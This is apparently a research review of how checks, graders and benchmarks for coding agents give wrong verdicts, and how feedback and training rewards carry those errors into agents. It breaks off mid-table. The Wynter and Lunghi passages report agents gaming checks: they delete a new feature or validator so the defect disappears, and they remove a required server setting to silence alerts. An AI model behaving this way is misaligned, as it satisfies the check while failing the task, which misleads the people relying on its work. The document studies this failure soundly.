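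After OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, it audited Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents working with a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of all 731). Human engineers, five per task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, not counting any among the 445 that the filter did not flag.

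Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, but if 27.4% to 34.1% are broken, only 65.9% to 72.6% are sound, so at least 8% to 14% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Some broken tasks have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, which lets incomplete patches pass. The human reviewers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

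### Incorrect patches that pass

Finding false acceptances requires a sample of work that passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used all 11,041 patches with which the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had passed tasks. They strengthened the benchmark's tests as follows:

1. A language model writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch.
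2. A program finds the lines of code that affect the patched lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for lines that no test runs.
3. The model writes altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is equivalent to the reference patch.
4. If a faulty version passes the new tests, the model writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

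One Django task is to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The reference patch first converts the password to text. The original test uses only a text password, so it accepts 25 patches that omit the conversion. A new test with a non-text password rejects them.

The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%). The table shows four of the top five agents. The last column applies the error formula, assuming that the new tests are always right and that the original tests rejected no correct patch.

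| Agent | Original score | New score | Rank | Implied *α* of the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 | 44% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 | 35% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3 → 8 | 40% |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4 → 3 | 36% |

The ranking changed because the original tests accepted a larger share of some agents' incorrect patches than of others'. But the new scores are close, with only 16 tasks separating TRAE from first place, so chance could explain some of the reordering.

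New tests can also reject correct patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, a review of 33 studies, point out that 53 of the 500 tasks at first included new tests tied to the reference patch's particular behaviour. Yu and colleagues revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation, but they may have missed some. OpenAI's reviewers might also have called the new test in the Django example too wide, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention non-text passwords.

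The number of errors an audit finds also depends on how thorough it is. UTBoost, an earlier set of added tests, lowered TRAE's score by only 1 point. According to Wu and colleagues, UTBoost also changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches by correcting how the benchmark parses its test logs, without any new tests.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes a more cautious method. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed, so the study ran the rest of the project's tests as well. It used 20 repetitions to exclude flaky tests, and counted a patch as incorrect if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. This lowered the score of the agent CodeStory from 62.2% to 57.0% and that of OpenHands from 53.0% to 49.2%. Across three agents, 68 of 877 passing patches (7.8%) were incorrect by this standard. The result is harder to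 dispute than one from newly written tests, because these tests already existed and reflect the projects' own expectations.

In the same study, the researchers generated tests to compare each of the 877 patches with the reference patch, and found that 260 behaved differently. They inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. A patch that behaves differently from the reference therefore needs a closer look, though inspection often fails to show whether it is correct.

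In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. To find false acceptances, they examined 1,854 distinct passing patches by a 9-billion-parameter model. They counted a patch as a false acceptance only if two other models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same output for the original code and the reference patch, but a different output for the patch being checked.

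By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were incorrect and another 37.3% were undetermined. If the other verdicts are right, the true share of incorrect patches is between 26.1% and 63.4%. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because when two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the confirmed false acceptances, one agreed with 10 and the other with 12.

Zhang and colleagues looked for false rejections by having two models examine the tests for 2,001 tasks. Whenever a test seemed to require something the issue did not specify, a model wrote a different patch that followed the issue and ran the test on it. In 1,091 tasks (55%), a test rejected a patch that the models considered reasonable.

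In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the 9-billion-parameter model failed in all eight attempts had one of these faulty tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This fits Anthropic's advice that a 0% pass rate over many attempts usually indicates a broken task. But the other 26% had no such fault, so a developer who deletes every unsolved task also loses some that are simply hard. Repairing a task's description can be better than deleting the task. In one case, adding a single sentence raised the model's result from zero to seven successes in eight attempts.

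### Testing a check on known answers

A developer can catch many of these errors before using a check, by running it on work whose correct verdict is already known. For the refund script, the tests could be:

| Test | Work to grade | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution must pass | One refund of $30 | Wrong expected amount, broken setup |
| Empty work must fail | No refund; no refund, but a message that claims one | A script that passes everything or trusts the message |
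| Valid alternatives must pass | A $30 refund stored as "30.00"; a refund as store credit, if policy allows it | A comparison that is too strict |
| Planted faults must be caught | A refund of $80; two refunds of $30; a changed address | Missing conditions |

Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, because it shows that the task is solvable and the grader works. But a reference solution can pass even if the task is unfair. In some Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, and the tests checked only one location. A reference solution by someone who knew that location would pass, while an agent that saved the script elsewhere would fail.

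Testing a check with an empty response takes little effort and can reveal serious faults. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites a finding from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of good practices that Zhu, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. A database comparison makes this mistake whenever the correct result is an unchanged database, as when a customer asks for a refund that the shop should refuse. On such a task, the script also has to check that the agent told the customer about the refusal.

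Testing a check against valid alternative solutions takes more effort, because someone has to find or write them. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs model-written tests on 82,579 patches for 619 tasks. With the best method, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference patch in 59.29% of tasks. In only 9.21% of tasks did they also accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. This second requirement is harder to meet when there are more patches, and the labels come from the original benchmarks' tests, which can be wrong. Still, the gap suggests that handling the reference patch correctly is weak evidence that a test will judge other patches correctly.

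Planting faults is an old software testing technique called mutation testing. The share of planted faults that a check catches is not the same as 1 − *α*, because agents may make mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree about which work is correct. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments per patch. All five judgments agreed for only 118 patches (62.4%). This disagreement adds uncertainty to any estimate of *α* or *β*.

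### An audit of τ-bench's grader

In Chen's τ-bench study, described in the first section, the benchmark's grader left the reference solution's result in the database, and Chen's harness then graded that result instead of the agent's. This raised the recorded success rate from 65.5% to 94.3%.

The 4,320 runs covered four agents and 30 retail tasks, with six models playing the customer in two languages and three repetitions of each combination. Chen could not reproduce the runs because the models' provider offered neither a fixed random seed nor unchanging model versions, so the correction depends on replaying the recorded tool calls. Two results suggest that the replay works. All 33,402 replayed tool results matched the recorded ones character for character, and the 137 runs that had hit the step limit, which the fault could not affect, kept their original verdicts.

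The correction turned 1,244 passes into fails and no fails into passes. Judged against the corrected verdicts, the original ones had a false rejection rate of 0 and a false acceptance rate of 83% (1,244 of the 1,491 runs that failed after correction). The remaining failed runs had also failed the original grading, which could still fail a run for hitting the step limit or for missing required text in the agent's messages.

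| Agent | Recorded | Corrected | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 → 4 |

Neither the recorded nor the corrected verdicts establish a single best agent. DeepSeek led Qwen3.7-Plus by 0.28 points in the recorded scores (95% confidence interval −0.82 to 1.38), and Qwen3.7-Plus leads Qwen3.8-Max by 1.20 points in the corrected ones (−3.54 to 5.95). But a developer who relied on the recorded scores would have had no reason to prefer Qwen3.7-Plus to DeepSeek, and after correction it leads DeepSeek by 8.80 points (1.98 to 15.62).

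Chen then built eight tests for graders. Three use known answers:

- Empty work must fail, and so must work that only claims success.
- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling of a required output must pass.

The other five concern the stored data:

- Grading must not change the database.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same database.
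- The order in which runs are graded must not matter.
- If the grader crashes, it must restore the database and report the error.
- When a session ends, the database must still contain what the agent left there.

The second or last of these five would have revealed the τ-bench fault without any calls to a model.

Chen checked whether the eight tests could detect a faulty grader by planting faults in it, such as passing every run or ignoring the database. Chen applied each of 21 altered graders to τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial set. In 57 of the 63 combinations, the altered grader demonstrably behaved differently from the original, and the tests caught 54 of these. They missed the same altered grader on all three task sets, the one described in the first section that suppresses its own errors.

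Chen designed both the faults and the tests, so the result of 54 out of 57 does not predict how many unknown faults the tests would catch. Four of the eight tests were redundant for these faults because the other four caught everything they did. Chen also tried to apply the tests to a second, independently built benchmark but could not, because an outside program cannot reconstruct the reference solution's final state from the benchmark's records.

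### Benchmark tools that do not match their documentation

A check can also give a wrong verdict when a tool the agent used is faulty. Suppose the shop's refund tool returned "refund paid" without recording anything. A script that reads the database would fail an agent that did everything right, while a script that reads the tool's message would pass a run in which the customer got no money.

Bellibatlu and colleagues looked for such faults in 34 tools that are supposed to change data: 19 from τ²-bench, 7 from AgentDojo, 5 from MM-ToolSandbox and 3 from MedAgentBench. They chose τ²-bench and MedAgentBench because they already knew of defects there, and AgentDojo and MM-ToolSandbox to see whether similar defects occur elsewhere. The results therefore show that such defects exist but not how common they are.

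For most of the tools, the researchers wrote a contract with preconditions, effects and frame conditions, and linked its clauses to the tool's documentation where possible. A program then called each tool with various arguments in a fresh copy of its environment and compared the data before and after. A person read the source code to confirm any mismatch. The researchers wrote no contracts for MedAgentBench and examined its code by hand instead. They counted a simplification as harmless only if the agent could read about it.

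They confirmed seven tool defects and one grader fault. At least one defect in each benchmark contradicts text that the agent can read:

| Benchmark | What the agent can read | What the tool does |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | The write "executed successfully" | Changes no record |
| τ²-bench | Data can be added only to an active phone line | Adds data to a suspended line and bills for it |
| AgentDojo | A scheduled payment can be made recurring or not | Can switch recurrence on but not off |
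| MM-ToolSandbox | Results can be sorted by a chosen field | Ignores the chosen field |

MedAgentBench simulates a hospital's electronic health records. When an agent sends a request to change a record, such as to enter a measurement, the software checks whether the request is valid JSON, then reports success without changing the record. The benchmark's paper documents this simplification, but the agent's instructions and tool descriptions don't mention it. An agent that reads the record back would find its change missing and might send the request again.

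MedAgentBench's grader doesn't detect the missing change because it treats the success message as evidence. Of the 150 tasks that require a change, it grades 60 from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also reads some stored data but never checks for the change. The published success rates on these tasks range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models. These rates are still useful for comparing models, but they measure whether a model sent the expected request, not whether any patient's record changed.

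A defect affects scores only if agents trigger it. The τ²-bench defect could alter data that the grader reads in 1,135 of 2,285 telecom tasks, but none of the reference solutions triggers it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore constructed runs that do. For each of the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution adds data to a line, they suspended the line first and reactivated it afterwards. The grader passed all 1,120 runs, although the benchmark's documentation forbids adding data to a suspended line. After they repaired the tool so that it blocked this action, the grader failed all 1,120. Nobody has measured how often real agents trigger the defect.

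They then audited every tool that changes data, but only for AgentDojo. At least 5 of the 25 tools do not match their documentation. They had not suspected one of these before the audit. It marks calendar events as cancelled, but the events still appear in listings that should omit them.

The real number may be higher, because the checking program misses most faults. When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted 51 faults in real tools, the program caught 11, missed 33, and could not give a usable verdict on the other 7. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the fault, but no test call revealed a change in behaviour. To detect a missing precondition, for instance, the program has to find a case that violates it, such as a suspended line that belongs to the right customer. Some of the planted changes may have had no effect. In a small practice environment where the researchers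 could tell which faults changed behaviour, 225 of 229 went undetected.

False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 of the program's reports on planted faults were correct, but it reported 2 of 5 harmless cases designed to look like defects. In one, a call set a booking's baggage to the number of bags it already had. The data stayed the same, so the program wrongly reported that the tool ignores the argument.

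The researchers had already found seven of the eight confirmed faults by reading source code, and a simple code scan found the eighth, so the checking program mainly confirmed known faults. It reported no violation in 17 of AgentDojo's 25 tools, but it missed so many planted faults that those tools may well have defects too.

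## What agents do with check results during a task

An agent that receives check results during a task can correct its work, but it may also act on a result that is incomplete or wrong.

### The feedback loop

When an agent writes code, the loop usually works like this:

1. The agent edits the code.
2. The harness runs the check, or the agent runs it as a tool.
3. The check returns a list of findings, each describing one violation.
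4. The agent reads the findings and revises the code.
5. The check runs again, and the loop ends when no findings remain or the agent reaches a limit on rounds or tokens.

For a refund, the harness instead checks the proposed call before executing it, as with contracts, and the agent revises the call.

Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay $300 on order A17. The contract rejects the call because the customer paid only $80. The harness could return either of these messages:

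| | Message to the agent |
|---|---|
| Poor | "Precondition failed." |
| Better | "`refund` call for order A17, `amount`: 300. Refunds may not exceed the customer's payment of $80. No money has left the account. Look up the price of the returned item and refund that amount." |

The better message gives the fault's location, the broken rule and the goal of the repair. It also makes clear that the refund did not go through, so the agent has no reason to reverse it. The repair goal matters most here because an agent that knew only the location and the rule might lower the amount to $80, which the contract accepts even though the shop owes $30. OpenAI's linter messages also include repair instructions.

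The amount of detail can determine whether feedback helps. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews 628 studies on improving the quality of model-written code. One of them, EffiLearner, asked the model CodeLlama-70B to speed up its programs. The revised code took 51.9% longer to run when the model received only a program's total time and memory use, but 9.6% less time when it received measurements for each line. Longer explanations are not always better, though. In another reviewed study, the plain output of a security analyser helped every model, while explanations by a stronger model mainly helped models that were good at following instructions.

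### Findings about rules the agent does not know

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested whether findings help agents repair violations of project rules. The study used 30 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects across 25 of the pull requests and left the other 5 correct. In one defect, a module for stored data imports code for web pages, much like the violation of the shop's rule on `data/` and `web/`. In another, a new command lacks the test that the project requires.

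Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times in each of two conditions. In the first, agents worked alone and had to review the change against the project's conventions and fix any problems. In the second, they had to fix violations found by CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but no finished patch. If findings remained after the first attempt, the agent got a second attempt.

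The agents had no build tools, so they could not compile code or run tests. Wynter compiled the repaired code afterwards and checked whether the new feature was still there. The table counts a run as repaired only if it passed both checks. It also includes a version of the checker that did not report deleted files.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, findings without deletion check | Repaired, findings with deletion check |
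|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 54% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 70% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 85% | 93% |

Most of the gain came from rules that an agent could not infer from the code. When the code itself revealed the defect, such as a call to a function that no longer exists, agents without findings had repaired it in 14 or 15 of 15 runs before the compile test, so findings could add little. On rules about the project's structure and required tests, agents without findings repaired the defect in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, depending on the model, and agents with findings did so in 35 to 45.

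Wynter also gave Haiku and Sonnet general advice, in the form of comments from GitHub Copilot's automated code review in its default configuration. Haiku repaired 32% of runs and Sonnet 46%, which is not significantly better than when they worked alone. Copilot had access to the projects' own guides, but nobody had given it a list of rules to enforce.

Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops and sells the checker. The company had configured it with each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects break. The checker detected all 31 defects at least in part, while nine free analysis tools without project-specific rules together detected 8. A real project's rules are likely to be less complete, so agents would probably gain less.

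The comparison also favours the checker in other ways. The agents given its findings had different instructions and could make a second attempt. The agents working alone had no compiler, and compiling the Rust projects and running a standard linter on them revealed 6 of the 31 defects. The improvement is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it, but they make its exact size uncertain.

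### Deleting the feature

Agents often removed a defect by deleting the new file that contained it. This satisfies an instruction to fix any problems the change introduces, but the project loses the feature. The table shows in how many of 125 runs the agent eliminated the defect by removing the feature.

| Model | Alone | Findings without deletion check | Findings with deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
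| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The deletion check reports a missing file as a new finding, so the agent has to restore the file and repair it. The check significantly raised the repair rates of Haiku and Sonnet. Fable's rate rose by 8 percentage points, but the increase was not significant, partly because some of the code it kept did not compile.

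When Fable worked alone, its repair rate was 45%, but a score that counted only whether the defect was gone would have put its success rate at 80%. That score would also have ranked Fable above Sonnet, which repaired slightly more runs.

Agents can satisfy a check, including the deletion check, and still miss its purpose. The deletion check looks for deleted or emptied files, so it cannot detect when an agent removes a feature but keeps the file. In two Python pull requests, a validator for incoming data used an import that the project forbids. In 21 of the repairs across all conditions, agents removed the new behaviour but kept the file, typically by deleting the validator. Deleting the validator also removed the import, but the program no longer validated the data. A test that submits invalid data would catch this, but the agents could not run tests.

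### Correct changes and incomplete findings

Without the checker, agents usually edited code even when nothing was wrong with it. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku made unnecessary edits in 16 of 25 runs, Sonnet in all 25 and Fable in 20. In its other 5 runs, Fable deleted the feature. When the agents used the checker, it reported nothing to fix, and they made no edits in any of the 75 runs.

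The instructions may explain much of this difference. An agent told to review a change and fix its problems may assume there are some, while an agent told to fix the findings in an empty list has nothing to fix. Wynter did not test both groups with the same instruction.

An agent may also stop too early if it treats the findings as a complete list. One pull request added a required parameter to a function without updating four existing calls, and the checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs with this finding, Haiku corrected that call and left the other three broken. Without the checker, it repaired the defect in all five runs. Sonnet and Fable gave the new parameter a default value, which fixed all four calls.

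CodeAssure Labs has since changed the checker to report all four calls. Wynter also suggests telling agents to look for related problems that the checker did not report, but did not test whether this helps.

### Ready-made checks for rules the agent knows

In Wynter's study, the findings often gave agents information they did not have. In *Rules to Tools*, Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a check still helps when the agent already has the rule in writing. The agents had to repair programs that had failed tasks from SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. All of them ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

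Both groups of agents received the same written description of each check, including its test inputs and the permitted error, and both could run Python. Only one group could also call a finished program that ran the checks. One check, for example, rotates a mathematical field by 0.41 radians and requires the results to agree to within a relative error of 10⁻⁷. An agent with only the description had to program this test itself.

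The table gives the number of fully repaired programs.

| Tasks | Written rules | Written rules and ready-made checks |
|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks not used to develop earlier checks | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Seven more such tasks | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Both sets combined | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Twelve tasks in a larger comparison | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Five tasks used to develop the checks | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

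The difference between 26 and 29 repairs is weak evidence that the ready-made checks work better than the written rules. The checks did better on three of the 15 tasks, the written rules did better on one, and eleven were tied. For the first eight tasks, the difference was 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.5 to 43.75), and a single task accounts for all of that difference. The larger gain on the last five tasks is harder to generalise, because the researchers had already worked on those tasks when they developed the checks.

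The checks also did not always work by pointing to the fault. Only one of the three tasks that favoured them began with a violation they could detect. In the task that accounts for the whole difference among the first eight, the starting program passed all five checks. Both successful agents then found and repaired the faults with Python code they wrote themselves. The checks may have helped by ruling out other causes, but with two attempts per group, the result could also be chance.

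The two studies' results probably differ because the findings in Wynter's study gave agents rules they would otherwise have had to discover, while Ning and colleagues' checks only saved agents from writing a test that was already described to them. Wynter's results fit this explanation, since findings made no difference for defects visible in the code. In Ning and colleagues' first 15 tasks, agents with written rules also had little room to improve, but this can't explain the tie in the larger comparison, where almost half the attempts failed.

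The studies used different models and kinds of task, so the explanation remains untested. Even if it is right, a check may help an agent that already has the rule, as in the TellOnce experiments, because the agent may forget to apply it. A check that runs automatically can remind the agent, but Ning and colleagues' agents had to call the checks themselves.

### Repeated linter feedback

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o up to ten rounds of feedback on programs it had written for 470 Python tasks. The feedback came from Pylint and from Bandit, a linter for security faults. The prompt placed each finding directly above the line it concerned and marked where the faulty code began and ended.

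A revision can be worse than the code it replaces, so the loop keeps it only if its score is at least as high as the old code's. A program that fails a test scores −∞. Otherwise, its score is minus the total weight of its findings, where a security finding weighs between 10 and 30 and any other finding weighs 3. If both versions fail their tests, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight.

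These are the results when the model received two findings per round:

| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a security finding | 45.1% | 13.4% |
| With a style finding | 85.9% | 18.2% |
| With a Pylint warning | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| With a Pylint error | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| Passing their tests | 36.7% | 46.6% |

The model also received details of any failed tests, so the increase in programs that passed their tests may not be due to the linters. Most of the improvement came early, and by the third or fourth round many programs had stopped improving. Giving the model only one finding per round worked worse than giving it several. About 5% of the proposed revisions had more security findings than the code they were meant to improve.

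In one of the paper's examples, a revision removes a finding but breaks the program. A function counts the rows of a database table and inserts the table's name directly into the query. Bandit flags this because an attacker could insert commands in the same way. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the usual remedy for values in a query. Blyth and colleagues count this finding as resolved, but SQLite, the database in the example, does not accept a placeholder for a table name, so the new function would print an error and return no count. The scoring rule would reject this revision if the old version passed a test that the new one fails. If the old version already failed its tests, the loop could keep the revision because it has fewer findings.

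Blyth and colleagues used Bandit both to provide the feedback and to measure security. Fewer Bandit findings show that the model can satisfy Bandit's checks, but the programs may still be insecure in ways that Bandit cannot detect.

### Alerts that conflict with the task

In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) measured security independently of the linters that gave the feedback. They tested DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen2.5 models. In their main method, Semgrep checks the code after each line. If it raises an alert, the harness deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the rule, the type of weakness, Semgrep's message and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue.

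One study compared four ways of giving linter feedback with no feedback on RiskyPy, a set of tasks chosen because linters tend to flag the solutions. For all three models, each of the four significantly increased the share of programs that worked and had no alerts. But the share that worked and were secure, according to an LLM judge, rose significantly in only 2 of these 12 comparisons, both with DeepSeek. The judge is also an imperfect standard, since two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

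Whether an alert helped depended on the model and on the change the alert required. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model solved the problem minus the percentage in which it broke a working program.

| What Semgrep flags | Required change | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe XML parser | Replace the parser | +28.3 | +3.0 | −6.1 |
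| `eval`, which runs text as code | Restructure the program | +63.6 | −33.3 | −31.6 |
| A server that accepts outside connections | None, because the task requires them | −23.1 | −15.9 | −25.9 |

The last row comes from BaxBench, where models write web applications that run in isolated containers. The tests can reach an application only if it accepts connections from outside its container. Semgrep flags this setting because it can expose a server to attackers, but BaxBench's specification requires it.

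The prompt told the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task. They still removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases where the program had worked without feedback. With DeepSeek, the share of working applications fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that the benchmark's attacks broke into also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but attacks can't succeed if they can't reach the server. Someone who looked only at the alerts and attack results would conclude that the feedback had made the applications safer.

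Models did not follow every mistaken alert. Many RiskyPy tasks require requests to web addresses that the program receives while it runs, and Semgrep also flags these requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of these cases. But the BaxBench result suggests that an instruction to put the task first is not a reliable safeguard. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them. They also propose letting the model fix the flagged code or justify it, which nobody has tested in this setting.

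The models in this study wrote single programs and could not run them. A coding agent that starts the server and tries to connect to it might notice the fault and restore the setting.

### Feedback compared with more attempts

A feedback loop gives the model several chances to write a good program, so comparing it with a single attempt does not isolate the effect of the feedback. Kadam therefore allowed each method the same number of model calls. In the feedback loop, the model received up to three findings per round from Pylint, Bandit and Safety, a tool that looks for vulnerable dependencies. The loop kept a revision only if it passed the task's example tests and had fewer findings.

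The alternative generated four programs without giving the model any feedback, discarded those that failed the example tests, and selected the remaining program with the lowest weighted count of findings. The table shows the results for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, with four calls per task for both methods.

| Measure | One attempt | Best of four | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a security finding | 44.8% | 35.6% | 15.4% |
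| Programs with a maintainability finding | 81.7% | 73.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct and secure on CWEval | 49.5% | 55.4% | 56.3% |
| Correct and secure on BaxBench | 33.0% | 40.1% | 38.4% |
| Readability score from an LLM judge (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Correct on HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 94.0% | 86.1% |

The feedback loop reduced findings far more than choosing from four attempts did, but overall it was at best about as good on the other measures. Kadam tested four models on four measures that neither method directly optimised: code complexity and the three measures in the middle of the table that do not count findings. The loop was clearly better in only one of these 16 comparisons, and the judge gave the loop's code lower scores for all four models.

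The loss of correctness on HumanEval+ may not apply to new problems. The benchmark is old enough that models have probably seen its tasks during training. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended, no method clearly changed the share of correct solutions.

Kadam also tested complete coding agents on DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks in whole software projects. The feedback loop solved fewer tasks than best-of-four with all 13 models, by 0.1 to 9.1 percentage points. Many of these differences could be due to chance when taken alone, but all were in the same direction. For general linter findings, a developer may do as well or better by having the agent make several attempts and using the linter to choose between them. This may not hold for the project rules in Wynter's study, because an agent that does not know a rule could break it in all four attempts.

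## Check results as a training reward

Using a check's verdict as a training reward changes the model itself, so a mistake in the check can affect every later task. The same mistake in a verdict the agent receives during a task affects only that piece of work.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks whose results a verifier can score. The verifier is usually a program, but some developers use an LLM judge. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe one round of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm:

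1. The model makes several independent attempts at the same task.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm computes each attempt's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

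Suppose the refund agent attempts order A17 four times, and the script wrongly rejects a correct refund stored as "30.00":

| Attempt | Reward, correct script | Advantage | Reward, faulty script | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds $30, stored as "30" | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Refunds $30, stored as "30.00" | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refunds $80 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refunds nothing | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

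The false rejection lowers the group's mean from 0.5 to 0.25. The update now discourages the second attempt as much as it discourages the $80 refund, and it discourages the two attempts that were actually wrong less than it should. It reinforces the first attempt more strongly, so the agent still learns to refund $30 but also learns to prefer writing "30".

If the second attempt had been the only correct one, all four rewards would have been 0. Every advantage would also have been 0, so the agent would have learned nothing from the group. This happens often in mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with eight attempts per problem. Early in training, their rule-based verifier found no correct attempt for 50% of the problems, while a more careful review by language models found none for 35%.

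A false acceptance instead reinforces an error. If the script handled "30.00" properly but passed the $80 refund, the first three attempts would each have an advantage of +0.58, and the update would make overpaying more likely.

### Random errors

False acceptances, at rate *α*, and false rejections, at rate *β*, multiply the gap between two agents' scores by 1 − *α* − *β*. The same factor applies to learning. Subtracting the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward leaves only the difference between the average rewards of correct and incorrect attempts, and random errors shrink this difference by the same factor. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces this result through several of them.

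The result assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt is correct, not on the task, the wording of the answer or anything else the model could change. The factor is also exact only if the algorithm subtracts the mean and makes no further adjustment. Rad and colleagues show that when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation *σ*, the gap between the average advantages of correct and incorrect attempts is (1 − *α* − *β*)/*σ*. If half the attempts are correct, error rates of *α* = 0.20 and *β* = 0.05 reduce this gap from 2 to about 1.52.

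If the factor is positive, the model improves, and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that it eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect verifier. If the factor is zero, the reward contains no information, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs while adding random errors to the verdicts, and accuracy switched between rising and falling where the theory predicts.

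But real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can also mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi report that the model in that experiment scored 20.8 without added errors. With a factor of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Many developers also penalise the model for moving far from its starting point. Under such a penalty, the factor also affects the final accuracy, so longer training may not close the gap.

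Other experiments in the survey fit the theory only partly. One study reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a factor of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the study reversed only 30%, although the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

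In another study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so they should have taught the model nothing. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that Qwen's training data already included the benchmark's problems. An improvement by a Qwen model on an old mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was good enough.

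### Errors that a model can learn

Most faulty checks make the same mistake every time on the same kind of work. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how such systematic errors affect training. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four attempts per question, and introduced one fault at a time into a correct verifier. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new questions after training.

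| Verifier during training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
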